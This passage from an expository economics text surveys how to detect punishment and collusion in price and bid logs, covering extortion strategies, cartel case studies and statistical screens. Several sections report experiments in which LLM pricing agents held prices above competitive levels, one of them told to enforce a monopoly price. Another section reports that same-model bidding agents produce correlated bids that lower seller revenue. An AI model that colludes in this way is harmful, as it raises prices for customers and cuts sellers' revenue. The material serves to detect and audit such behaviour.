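whatever the rival does. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof. Under these four equations, the change in the agent's probability of cooperating from one round to the next equals α times its expected payoff in that round, plus β times the rival's, plus γ. Over N rounds these changes add up to the difference between the last probability and the first, which can't be larger than 1. Their average is therefore at most 1/N, and it shrinks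 to zero as the game goes on.

Extortion is the case where γ = −(α + β) and the ratio χ = −β/α is greater than 1. The relationship then becomes

agent's payoff − 1 = χ × (rival's payoff − 1),

where 1 is what each player earns when both defect. The agent's gain over mutual defection is always χ times the rival's gain. For an extortion factor of 3, the four probabilities are 1 − 4α, 1 − 13α, 7α and 0, and Press and Dyson's example takes α = 1/26, which gives 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0.

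If the rival cooperates in every round, this extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and earns an average of 3.73 per round, while the rival earns 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3. If the rival always defects, the extortioner soon defects permanently and both earn 1 per round. The rival therefore does best by always cooperating, even though it earns much less than the 3 per round that each would get if both always cooperated.

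Tit-for-tat is the fair limit of this family, with a factor of exactly 1 (α = 1/5, β = −1/5, γ = 0). In a log, an extortioner looks like a reciprocator that sometimes defects without provocation, in this example after 15% of the rounds in which both cooperated. A reciprocator that makes random errors would also do this, but it would sometimes cooperate by accident after mutual defection, which an extortioner never does.

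### Scoring a log for extortion

With these payoffs, a strategy is extortionate only if p_DD = 0, p_CD + p_DC is less than 1, and p_CC equals (2(p_CD + p_DC) + 1)/3. Estimates from a real log will hardly ever satisfy the last condition exactly. Extort-2 is extortionate by design, but in the 20-round log above its estimated p_CC is 1, when the condition requires 0.72.

Knight and colleagues therefore measure how far the estimates are from the nearest strategy that fits the equations. They choose the α and β that minimise

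(p_CC − 1 − 2α − 2β)² + (p_CD − 1 + α − 4β)² + (p_DC − 4α + β)² + p_DD².

The minimum is the distance score, and −β/α is the estimated extortion factor. For the 20-round log, the best fit is α = 0.08 and β = −0.155, which gives a distance of 0.04 and a factor of 1.94, compared with a true factor of 2. Some of this accuracy is luck, because if Extort-2 had cooperated after two, rather than one, of the rival's five one-sided defections, the estimated factor would have been 1.51.

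An analyst needs both numbers, as the values for some familiar rules show:

| Rule | Distance | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0.06 | −2.89 |
| Always cooperate | 1.24 | 0.06 |

A player that always defects is close to the extortionate strategies, and only its negative factor gives it away.

Knight and colleagues applied the method to a library of prisoner's dilemma strategies. They ran each 2,000-round match 60 times, and for the programs designed as extortioners they recovered the intended factor to within 0.01. In a tournament of 204 strategies, Extort-2 outscored its opponent in 85% of its matches but came 200th in total score, because both players defected in 65% of rounds. The top-scoring strategy, found by an evolutionary search, outscored its opponent in only 23% of matches. Its distance score was usually high and occasionally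 low, since it cooperated with strong opponents and extorted weak ones. An auditor who tested such an agent only against strong opponents would miss the extortion.

The tournament also shows that the method can miss unused threats. Tit-for-tat's rule has a distance of 0 and a factor of 1, but its average measured distance was 0.77 and its median factor was 0.06, the value for unconditional cooperation. Cooperative opponents seldom defected against it, so the method filled in the missing responses using tit-for-tat's high cooperation rate. Extortion is easier to detect because an agent has to defect to take the larger share.

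### How people respond to extortion

In theory, a payoff-maximising player will give in to an extortioner. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested this with 60 students, who each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what kind of opponent they faced. Half faced one of two extortionate programs, the harsher of which cooperated with probabilities 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0 (the factor-3 formula with α = 1/13). The other half faced a generous program, which also gave them a financial incentive to cooperate fully but was not designed to earn more than they did.

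People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortioners and 67.7% with the generous programs. The extortioners earned more than their human partners, as they must in theory, but they averaged only about 19 to 21 euro cents per round, while the generous programs averaged nearly 24. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 people facing a generous program.

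Against the harsher extortioner, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues regard this refusal to cooperate as costly punishment, perhaps driven by a sense of unfairness. But a simpler habit of reciprocating could account for at least part of it. Across the experiment, people cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. Anyone who reacts like that will cooperate less with a program that defects more, even if they haven't noticed that the split is unfair.

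Other experiments suggest when extortion is more likely to pay. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people attempt extortion but succeed only in games where it is part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, players in a position of power earned 27.1 cents per round if they behaved extortionately and 22.1 cents if they did not.

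Hilbe and colleagues could call the refusals punishment only because they had written the opponent's program and knew that cooperating would have earned the player more. They point out that this would be almost impossible to establish with two human players, because refusing to cooperate with someone who always defects is the best reply. The same problem arises when an analyst sees one firm's price fall after another's.

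### Regressing one price on the other

With prices, the standard tool is a regression of an agent's price on the prices from the previous period:

priceₜ = a + b × own priceₜ₋₁ + c × rival's priceₜ₋₁ + error.

The coefficient c measures how far the agent's price moves with each unit of the rival's last price, and b measures how much of the agent's own last price carries over. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used this equation on pairs of GPT-4 agents in the standard pricing game, with a separate constant a for each firm in each run. All the agents were told to maximise long-run profit. One prompt repeated that profit was important, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the Nash level under both prompts, and higher under the profit prompt.

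There were 21 runs of 300 periods for each prompt. Fish and colleagues left out the first 100 periods, so that every agent in the data had a full 100 periods of history to read. They split the rest into separate pairs of consecutive periods and alternated which firm's price they were explaining, which gave 2,100 observations per prompt. Standard errors are in brackets:

| | Profit prompt | Sales prompt |
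|---|---|---|
| Own previous price (b) | 0.484 (0.102) | 0.280 (0.083) |
| Rival's previous price (c) | 0.103 (0.046) | 0.022 (0.013) |
| Variation explained | 21% | 8% |

Under the profit prompt, if the rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower, and roughly half of that reduction carried over to each following period. Fish and colleagues read the positive c as a sign of reward and punishment, and the positive b as a sign that both persist for several periods. They also conclude that the reward-punishment scheme is steeper under the profit prompt. They support their overall interpretation with an analysis of the agents' written plans.

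The differences between the prompts in b and c both fall short of the usual threshold of two standard errors. The two values of c differ by 0.081, which is 1.7 times the standard error of that difference (about 0.048). The two values of b differ by about 1.6 standard errors.

The estimated reaction is also too small to deter undercutting. If both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.92 and one cuts to 1.66 for a single period, it gains about 0.075 in profit. If the other firm responds as the profit-prompt coefficients predict, its price falls by less than 3 cents at first and then recovers, which costs the firm that cut its price about 0.026 in total. Undercutting would therefore still be profitable. The agents may have reacted more strongly to large cuts than to small fluctuations, but a single average coefficient can't separate the two.

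### What a competitor would do anyway

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, object that prices also move together when firms only maximise current profit. The algebra of the standard pricing game shows why. Firm 1's most profitable price satisfies (p₁ − 1)(1 − q₁) = 0.25, where q₁ is its share of customers. If firm 2 changes its price slightly, firm 1's best price moves in the same direction by

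q₁q₂/(1 − q₁)

per unit. At the Nash price each firm sells to 47% of customers, so the slope is 0.42. If the rival charges the monopoly price and firm 1 gives its best reply, the shares are 62% and 22%, and the slope is 0.36. Depending on prices and the size of the cut, Tran and Yu put the best-response baseline at 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of a rival's price cut, so a positive coefficient is just what ordinary competition predicts.

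The exact benchmark for a regression coefficient is the slope at the prices the agents charged. Across Tran and Yu's runs, this slope ranges from 0.04, where prices were far above the monopoly level, to 0.43 near the Nash price. GPT-4's coefficient of 0.103 is within that range.

A rerun of Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment used newer OpenAI models, including a version of gpt-oss-20b told to maximise profit in the current period and ignore the future. Such an agent has no reason to punish a rival, because any benefit from deterrence comes later.

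| Agent | Coefficient on rival's previous price (95% interval) | Best-response slope |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, profit prompt | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-20b, sales prompt | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-20b, short-sighted | 0.21 ± 0.08 | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b, profit prompt | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.29 |

The short-sighted agent's coefficient is twice GPT-4's and three times that of the same model with a long-run goal. If the coefficient measured punishment, this order should be reversed. None of the five coefficients is larger than a best-responding firm's would be.

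Shared trends can also inflate the coefficient. If two agents both start with high prices and gradually lower them, each one's price will be correlated with the other's previous price even if neither is reacting to the other. Including a constant for each run removes differences in average price between runs but not the downward drift. Prices were still falling at the end of two of Tran and Yu's eight GPT-5.2 sessions.

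The regression fails completely when prices do not move. Tran and Yu trained two kinds of agent that, paired with copies of themselves, charged twice their cost in nearly every period. In their experiments with copied markets, one kind matched a rival's price cut in full and the other ignored it, but a regression on the logs of ordinary play could not tell them apart. They also told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hold the monopoly price and punish any cut. The model held the price so steadily that the coefficient was undefined. The same problem arises in prisoner's dilemma logs when some outcomes never occur.

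A possible refinement is to estimate separate coefficients for a rival's price cuts and rises. A firm that punishes undercutting should follow cuts more closely than rises, whereas a best-responding firm should follow small changes in either direction about equally. GPT-5.2 followed cuts by 0.44 per unit and rises by 0.18, but with eight sessions the difference (0.26 ± 0.33) could be due to chance. Its short-sighted version also followed cuts, by 0.26 per unit, and raised its prices too rarely for a comparison.

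### Uses that survive the objection

A regression can provide evidence that an agent ignores its rival if the coefficient is close to zero, the interval is narrow, and the rival's price varied a good deal. Under Tran and Yu's own prompt, Qwen3-8B priced well above the monopoly level with a coefficient of 0.00 ± 0.02. Retaliation against ordinary price movements is therefore a poor explanation for its high prices, though the agent might still react to a price cut larger than any in the log.

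A large coefficient can also be informative. An agent that copies its rival's last price has a coefficient near 1, more than twice the best-response slope in this game. If an analyst can calculate that slope from costs and demand, and has ruled out shared trends, a coefficient clearly above it means the agent is not maximising current profit. The analyst would still need to check whether the reaction makes undercutting unprofitable. Without cost and demand data, the best available comparison is a short-sighted version of the same agent in the same market.

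## Finding punishment in market data

Economists usually can't order a real firm to undercut its rivals and watch what happens. But market data can contain evidence of punishment if something disturbed the market, such as swings in demand that may have set off price wars, or a new rule that may have limited how hard firms could retaliate. In a few cases, investigators have also obtained the firms' own records of what they threatened and did.

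### Price wars when nobody has cheated

When firms can see every price cut immediately, an effective threat of retaliation deters price cuts, so the log contains no punishment. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that can't see what their rivals are doing. Each firm chooses how much to produce and then observes only the market price, which depends on total output and a random demand shock. A low price could therefore mean that a rival produced too much or that demand was weak.

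The firms respond by agreeing on a trigger price. They hold output down until the market price falls below the trigger, then produce at the Nash level for a fixed number of periods, and then go back to cooperating. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. Cheating and cooperating are equally attractive when the extra profit equals the expected loss from that added risk.

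Let π_C be a firm's expected profit in a cooperative period and π_N its expected profit in a price war. Let F be the probability that the price falls below the trigger even though everyone is cooperating, and K the length of a war. At the start of a cooperative period, the firm's expected profits are worth

V = π_N/(1 − δ) + (π_C − π_N)/(1 − δ + δ(1 − δᴷ)F).

The first term is what the firm would earn if everyone competed forever, and the second is the added value of colluding. False alarms reduce that added value more when price wars are long.

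The prisoner's dilemma from earlier shows how much noise can matter. Suppose δ = 0.95, and the signal the players watch triggers a punishment after 5% of rounds in which both cooperate and 30% of rounds in which one cheats. Punishments must then last at least six rounds to make cheating unprofitable, compared with two if the players could see each other's moves. Cooperation lasts 20 rounds on average before a false alarm. The players therefore spend 6 rounds out of every 26, or 23% of the time, punishing each other even though neither ever cheats.

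Since cheating doesn't pay, the firms in the model know that nobody has cheated and that a low price must reflect weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, a firm could overproduce without being punished.

Green and Porter argued that the high and low prices in recurring price wars could both be part of a single stable scheme, whereas economists had often read such wars as repeated failed attempts to form a cartel. In their model, noise triggers punishment even when every firm follows the scheme, so the punishment leaves a record that an analyst can look for. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise a later result by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, in which the best scheme can use one trigger to start a price war and another to end it, so real wars need not have a fixed length.

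Better information should make such price wars rarer. Nazzini and Henderson note in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* that firms with more data on demand and competitors' prices are less likely to mistake weak demand for cheating. If price wars between pricing programs are rare, the programs may not punish cheating, or they may seldom detect anything that looks like it.

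### Two price levels on the railways

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, looked for this pattern in the records of the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. Cartels were still legal, and this one openly set an official rate and gave each railway a share of the traffic. Ellison explained in a 2022 MIT lecture that the cartel's organiser, Albert Fink, had people count the grain wagons leaving Chicago. The railways knew how much each of them shipped, but any of them could still offer customers a secret discount. A railway whose traffic suddenly grew might have cheated or just had a good week.

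The data cover 328 weeks from January 1880 to April 1886. For each week, Porter knew the total tonnage of grain, the official rate, and whether the Great Lakes were open to ships. He also knew when railways entered or left the market. The rate averaged 24.6 cents per 100 pounds and ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents.

To separate price wars from changes in costs and demand, Porter estimated two equations together. Leaving out the adjustments for the time of year and for entry and exit, they are

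ln Q = α₀ − α₁ ln p + α₂L + u₁

ln p = β₀ + β₁ ln Q + β₂I + u₂.

The first equation describes demand. Q is the tonnage, p is the rate, L is 1 when the lakes are open and 0 otherwise, and α₁ is the elasticity, the percentage by which demand falls when the rate rises by 1%. The second describes pricing. I is 1 when the railways are cooperating and 0 during a price war, so β₂ measures how much higher the rate is under cooperation, after allowing for volume. The u terms are random shocks.

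Tonnage and rates affect each other, so estimating each equation requires an outside influence that appears only in the other. For the pricing equation, Porter used whether the lakes were open to ships. Ships were cheaper than trains, and a replication by Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, implies that opening the lakes cut demand for rail by about 36% at a given rate. If the opening had no direct effect on how the railways set their rates, as the model assumes, comparing open and closed weeks shows how the rate responds to volume. For the demand equation, the outside influence is the switch between cooperation and price war, which changes the rate but gives customers no other reason to ship more or less grain.

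Porter identified the price wars in two ways. One was to rely on reports in the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune*. The other was a switching regression, which treats I as unknown and gives each week the likelihood

λ × f(p, Q if cooperating) + (1 − λ) × f(p, Q if at war),

where λ is the share of weeks spent cooperating and f is the probability density of that week's rate and tonnage. The estimation works like the one for shares of tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and it also gives the probability that each week belonged to a war.

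The method needs an assumption about how the shocks are distributed. Ellison pointed out that if we know only that they average zero, two price levels look the same as a single level with shocks that cluster around two values. Porter assumed that the shocks follow a normal distribution, which has only one peak, so a second cluster of prices counts as evidence of a second regime.

Using the newspaper reports, Porter estimated β₂ at 0.38, which means rates were 46% higher under cooperation (e^0.38 = 1.46). The switching regression gave 0.545, or 72% higher. Mariuzzo and Walsh's replication gave 0.368 and 0.627, so the size of the second estimate depends somewhat on the details. The switching regression classified roughly a quarter of the weeks as price wars and explained 86% of the variation in prices, up from 32% with the newspaper reports. Some of that improvement is automatic, since the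 method uses prices to decide which weeks were wars.

Changes in costs are unlikely to explain some of the rate movements, such as the fall in the official rate from 35 cents to 16 in one week. Porter also used a statistical test to reject the hypothesis that the railways followed a single pricing rule throughout, with only demand and costs changing.

Two regimes are necessary for Green and Porter's explanation, but they do not show that one was punishment for suspected cheating in the other. The cartel could have kept collapsing and re-forming, for example. The estimated level of prices raises a further doubt. Economists summarise pricing behaviour with a conduct parameter θ, defined by

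(price − marginal cost)/price = θ/α₁.

θ is 0 when price equals marginal cost and 1 at the monopoly price. It is one third when three identical firms each choose the output that maximises their own current profit. If rates during price wars just covered marginal cost, Porter's estimates imply that θ was about 0.34 under cooperation. The "cooperative" rate would then be about what three railways would charge without any threat of punishment.

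### What started the price wars

Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, changed Porter's model in two ways. He allowed a demand shock in one week to carry over into the next, and he let the chance of a price war depend on what had happened the week before. The probability of cooperating next week became

e^(γW)/(1 + e^(γW)),

where W can include whether the railways are cooperating now and whether anything suspicious has happened.

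Allowing shocks to persist raised the estimated demand elasticity from 0.8 to 1.8. The lower estimate was puzzling because a cartel facing an elasticity below 1 could raise its rate and earn more revenue from less traffic. If we again assume that wartime rates just covered marginal cost, the new elasticity implies a θ of about 0.85 under cooperation. The cooperative rate now looked close to the monopoly rate and much harder to explain as ordinary competition.

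The price wars also turned out to be continuous. If the railways were cooperating one week, the chance that they would cooperate the next week was e^3.6/(1 + e^3.6), or 97%. During a war, that chance was 7%. These figures imply that cooperation lasted 38 weeks on average and a war 14 weeks. Some isolated weeks in the middle of a war, which Porter's method had classified as cooperation, were now counted as part of the war.

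Green and Porter's theory also requires wars to follow suspicious events. Ellison tested whether a war was more likely after one railway had an unusually large or small share of the traffic, or after total demand had been surprising. An unusually large share and surprises in demand both seemed to make a war more likely, but the statistical evidence was marginal. The direction of the demand effect is also unclear, because Ellison's lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, give unexpectedly low demand as the cause, while in the lecture itself he said it was high demand. The difference matters because low demand causes the false alarms in Green and Porter's model, whereas high demand at the official rate could be a sign that someone is secretly offering discounts.

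The estimated reactions were also too weak to deter cheating, so they do not count as enforcement. According to Ellison, a railway could gain 10% in market share by cheating while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points.

Fink may have been too slow to retaliate. Ellison also found signs of secret price cuts, which would fit that explanation. Or Fink may have reacted strongly to information that Ellison's variables captured only roughly, which would make the estimated reaction too small. A secret war might also have begun a week or more before the official rate fell, in which case the model's timing of the trigger would be wrong. More sophisticated statistics can't help much, because the record contains only about 8 to 11 price wars.

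Ellison could have assumed that the punishments were strong enough to deter cheating and then searched for the trigger, and he regards not doing so as a missed opportunity. Later researchers have taken this approach. It can help reconstruct a punishment rule when there are other reasons to believe one existed, but it can't establish that the rule existed, because it assumes that the threat worked.

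Mariuzzo and Walsh re-examined the cartel using an 1893 report to the US Senate, which showed when the cartel's rate departed from the rate recommended for all railways. By this measure the cartel was stable in 251 weeks, compared with 246 in Porter's switching regression and 203 in the newspaper reports. They found that the unstable periods closely resembled the ones Porter had inferred, which makes it less likely that his price wars were an artefact of his statistical assumptions.

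They also used prices on the New York grain market to measure surprises in demand. A futures price reflects what traders expected grain to cost, so the surprise is the difference between that price and the one that followed. These surprises preceded the unstable periods, while unusual movements in the railways' market shares did not seem to matter. This fits the idea that price wars broke out without any cheating, since a railway's cheating is unlikely to cause a surprise in New York grain prices. But a demand shock could also upset a cartel in other ways, such as by making members disagree about the right rate.

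Prices during the stable periods provide different evidence. If the threat of a price war stops firms from undercutting the cartel, the threat is stronger when demand is about to grow, because a war would then cost them more. The cartel can therefore sustain higher prices before a boom than before a slump, even if current demand is the same. Mariuzzo and Walsh found this pattern over the yearly cycle created by the harvest and the freezing of the lakes, though Ellison had earlier found little sign of such effects. Buyers' bargaining power could explain part of the pattern, since New York's grain stores needed the railways less as the reopening of the lakes approached.

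### Limiting the power to punish

A rule that limits punishment provides a more direct test. *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids* (Chassang and Ortner, 2018) studies auctions in which governments award construction contracts to the lowest bidder. Some governments reject bids below a minimum price. This should raise winning bids or leave them unchanged if the bidders are competing, but it can lower them if the bidders are colluding.

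Suppose three firms can each do a job for 80, and the government will pay at most 100. In a competitive auction, they bid the price down to 80. In a cartel, they pick one member at random to win each contract at 100, so each earns an average of 20/3, or 6.67, per auction. A member whose turn it isn't can bid just under 100 and earn nearly 20 from that auction. If the others respond by competing in every later auction, the cheater loses an average of 6.67 each time. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, those losses have a present value of 26.7, which is more than the cheater gained.

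Now the government introduces a minimum price of 90. The others can no longer punish a cheater by bidding the price down to 80. The most they can do is bid 90, and each firm then still wins a third of the contracts and earns 3.33 per auction. A cheater therefore loses 3.33 in each later auction. Those losses are worth only 13.3 today, less than the immediate gain of nearly 20. The cartel can't hold the price at 100 or at any other level above the minimum, so the price falls to 90. If the firms had been competing from the start, the same rule would have raised the price from 80 to 90.

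The example is extreme because real contracts differ and firms have different costs. When firms compete, a minimum price raises the bids that would have been below it and gives firms little reason to lower their other bids. A drop in winning bids that were well above the minimum is therefore hard to explain by competition.

Chassang and Ortner applied the test to public works auctions in Japan. Newswise's *How to Diminish Collusion in Public Procurement Auctions?* reports that the data covered more than 10,000 auctions in 14 cities between 2007 and 2016, for jobs such as repaving roads and refurbishing schools. Six cities introduced minimum prices during that time and eight did not. Figueiredo's *Minimum Price Restrictions* gives the sample as 10,553 auctions in Ibaraki Prefecture and describes the method as difference-in-differences, which compares the change in bids in the cities that adopted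 the rule with the change over the same period in the cities that did not. This removes any trend that affected all the cities equally.

The results matched the prediction for collusion, and Chassang and Ortner concluded that minimum prices had weakened cartels. Unlike a screen that only flags odd bids, the test concerns the threat that holds the cartel together, and it works even when nobody has ever deviated.

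Increased competition could still explain the lower prices. A city that introduced a minimum price may also have made other changes, such as advertising its contracts more widely. A guaranteed minimum might also attract new bidders, which could lower prices without affecting anyone's ability to punish. An analyst would therefore check whether the number of bidders changed, and whether bids fell among the firms that had been bidding all along.

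### What cartels wrote and said

Price records rarely settle a legal case. In their review of how governments regulate collusion, Chassang and Ortner explain that American plaintiffs have often used suspicious prices to persuade a court to open the firms' private files, then searched those files for evidence of an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court made getting those files harder by requiring evidence of a plausible agreement beyond similar behaviour by the firms. When investigators obtain private records, economists can compare the punishments in their models with what cartel members did.

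*Price wars and the stability of collusion* examines whether repeated price wars in the United States bromine industry between 1885 and 1914 supported collusion or destroyed it. The cartel's letters contain explicit threats of price wars and show that these threats were an important reason for firms to cooperate. The railway data could not provide this evidence about motive. The wars had various causes, one of which was that firms couldn't reliably tell whether others were keeping to the agreement, as Green and Porter's theory supposes.

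The record of the Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners founded in the late 1920s, is less favourable to the theory. In their 2001 article *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied detailed notes of its weekly meetings. The refiners adopted standard business practices to make any price cut easy to see, rather than fixing prices or output directly. At their meetings they interpreted these rules, decided whether someone had cheated, and explained actions that others might have mistaken for cheating.

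Genesove and Mullin found that some sugar refiners cheated and that the others retaliated only in a limited way. In the simplest models, nobody cheats, and any suspicion leads to a general price war. An analyst looking for a sudden, industry-wide fall in sugar prices could therefore have missed the punishments that took place. The refiners' meetings reduced false alarms, which may help explain why small punishments were enough.

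Competition authorities in Quebec tapped the phones of people who were fixing petrol prices in several towns. *Collusion with Asymmetric Retailers*, a 2013 article by Robert Clark and Jean-François Houde, uses court documents that summarise and quote these conversations. Retailers with lower costs or more stations had less to gain from an equal split of the market, so the cartel kept them in by letting them delay their price changes. A station that raises its price last is cheaper than its neighbours for a while and takes some of their customers. Clark and Houde estimate that these delays could transfer substantial sums between members and make cheating less frequent.

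Such a delay would look like undercutting in a price log. An analyst who saw one station keep its price low after the others had raised theirs, without any response from the others, might conclude that the cartel did not punish deviations. The recordings show that the delay was part of the agreement and acted as a reward.

### Petrol prices that rise and fall in cycles

Petrol prices in some cities follow a pattern called an Edgeworth cycle. Prices jump, then stations undercut one another for several days until margins are thin, and then prices jump again. In the standard theory, each firm looks only at its rival's current price and does what is best for itself from then on. It has no agreed price to defend and doesn't keep track of who departed from one, so the cuts can be ordinary competition for customers rather than punishment.

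Petrol prices in Perth, Australia, moved in cycles of about a week. Ellison's lecture describes Zhongmin Wang's study of a rule that took effect there in January 2001. Every station had to report its next day's price to the government by 2 pm and keep to it all day. Before the rule, BP usually raised its price first, around the middle of the day, and Caltex followed within two or three hours. Under the rule, a station that raised its price alone would be more expensive than its rivals for at least a day. The cycles disappeared at first but came back within four months, with BP and Caltex sharing the risk of raising prices first. Average margins barely changed after the first few weeks.

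The rule also slowed retaliation, since a station that undercut its rivals could keep its advantage until the next day. If only the threat of an immediate response had supported the margins, they should have fallen. But the rule is a weaker test than the Japanese minimum prices, because it delayed punishment by only hours and did not limit its severity. For firms that expect to compete for years, one extra day of profit may not make undercutting worthwhile.

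In *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos studied 15 years of the Perth market and found that the leading firms moved it to a new pattern over about three years. These firms used price leadership and experimental price changes to establish focal points, prices and timings that everyone could recognise and follow. Competition softened and margins rose.

This is strong evidence that firms can learn to coordinate through their prices, but weaker evidence of punishment. A station might follow the leader because it fears retaliation, or because following had become the most profitable choice given what everyone else was doing. To tell these apart, the analyst needs cases where a station broke the pattern, along with a best-response baseline for its rivals.

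### Pricing software in real markets

The best-known field evidence on pricing algorithms comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and co-authors. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that in areas with two stations, the study found margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software, while margins did not change at stations with no local competitor. The comparison matters because software might raise margins by predicting demand better, which would also help a station without competitors.

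The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Margins did not rise when only one of the two stations had adopted the software. When both had, margins rose, but only after about a year. Assad and co-authors take the delay as a sign that the algorithms had gradually learned to collude.

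The margins therefore point to weaker competition between stations, but the evidence of punishment is indirect. The delay fits programs that slowly learn to retaliate, and also programs that slowly settle into charging high prices together, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue happens in simulations. The software's fast responses to rivals could be punishment or ordinary best responses.

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, shows another way software can raise prices without punishment. The study uses hourly prices for seven allergy drugs, collected from five American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. According to Ellison's lecture, the fastest retailer changed each product's price an average of 1.89 times a day, while the three slowest changed theirs about once a month or less. The faster retailers were also cheaper, and the two slowest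 charged about 30% more than the fastest for the same products.

The two slowest retailers changed prices just after midnight on Sundays. This let Brown and MacKay measure how the fast retailers responded, by comparing weeks when a slow retailer changed its price with weeks when it didn't. The fast retailers took about 36 hours to react. They had little reason to hurry, since the slow retailer was unlikely to change its price again for weeks.

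Brown and MacKay attribute the high prices to this difference in speed. A slow firm knows that a faster rival will respond to its price. If the slow firm sets a low price, the rival will go low too, so the slow firm sets a high price and accepts being moderately undercut. In the standard pricing game, a firm that has to set its price first would charge about 1.64, and a rival choosing the best reply would charge about 1.54. Both prices are above the Nash price of 1.47. The slow firm earns about 0.237 and the fast one about 0.294, both more than the Nash profit of 0.223.

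The expected response keeps the slow firm in this example from cutting its price, so in a loose sense the firm is deterred. But the fast firm's response exactly matches the best-response baseline. A log from such a market would show supracompetitive prices and price cuts that follow a rival's cuts, even though neither firm is using a reward-punishment strategy.

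## Screens and regret audits for non-competitive behaviour

A price log can be hard to reconcile with competition even if it contains no deviations. Economists look for such logs with statistical tests called screens. A suspicious result is a reason to investigate further, because a screen does not identify what keeps prices high. Regret audits apply a similar idea to a single seller's pricing algorithm by estimating how much profit the seller passed up.

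### Steady prices and related bids

The simplest screen flags prices that hardly move. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006), Rosa Abrantes-Metz and co-authors studied the price of frozen perch sold to the US military before and after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. The average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation more than tripled, so their statistic, the standard deviation divided by the average, rose at least 3.5-fold. They then searched for groups of petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, with unusually steady prices between 1996 and 2002, and found none.

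A cartel has reasons to keep prices steady, since each change needs coordination and members may mistake it for cheating. But stable costs or long contracts can also keep prices steady. A screen for steady prices can miss cartels too, such as the American railway cartel, whose rates varied widely. Price wars make prices more variable, so this screen is least suited to a cartel that often has to punish its members.

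A second kind of screen compares bidders with one another. Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye, in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (2003), derived two properties that competitive bids should have if each firm's private costs are independent of the others'. The first, conditional independence, means that one firm's bid should not help predict another's once the analyst has accounted for publicly known influences on cost, such as a firm's distance from the site. To test this, the analyst predicts each bid from the public information and checks whether the prediction errors of two firms are correlated. The second, exchangeability, means that a firm should respond to its rivals' costs, not their identities. A firm that bids lower when one rival is close to the site should do the same when any other rival is equally close. A cartel member might ignore a nearby partner and respond only to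 outsiders.

Bajari and Ye applied the tests to road-maintenance contracts in the American Midwest. Most pairs of firms passed, and the evidence as a whole favoured competition. A careful cartel could also pass, because if every member adds 10% to its competitive bid, the bids remain independent and exchangeable.

Innocent firms can fail a screen if they all know something about a job that the analyst doesn't, such as that the ground is difficult. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this problem can be, using 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum network. Pairs of bidders that they treated as honest were so strongly correlated that a screen would have to ignore any correlation below a floor of 0.50 to 0.81 to keep false alarms at 5%. More data did not lower that floor.

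Bidding agents built on the same language model may also make correlated bids without any agreement. In an experiment with 20 models, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.053 between the unexplained parts of bids from two deployments of the same model, and almost none between different models. Such correlation can harm a seller even if each agent's bids look competitive on their own. For example, if two bids are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the seller receives the higher one, average revenue is 2/3 when the bids are independent but only 1/2 when they are always equal. This correlation involves no punishment, and no test that examines one agent at a time can detect it.

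### Missing close bids

The third screen comes from *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (2022), by Chassang, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner. In Japanese auctions where the lowest bid won, they measured the gap between each bid and the lowest rival bid, as a share of the maximum price the government would pay. Very small gaps were conspicuously rare, so winners could often have bid slightly more and still won.

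Suppose a firm bids 100 in many auctions and wins 25% of them, and that at 101 it would still have won 24.9%. If each job costs it c, bidding 101 would have raised its average profit by

0.249 × (101 − c) − 0.25 × (100 − c) = 0.149 + 0.001c.

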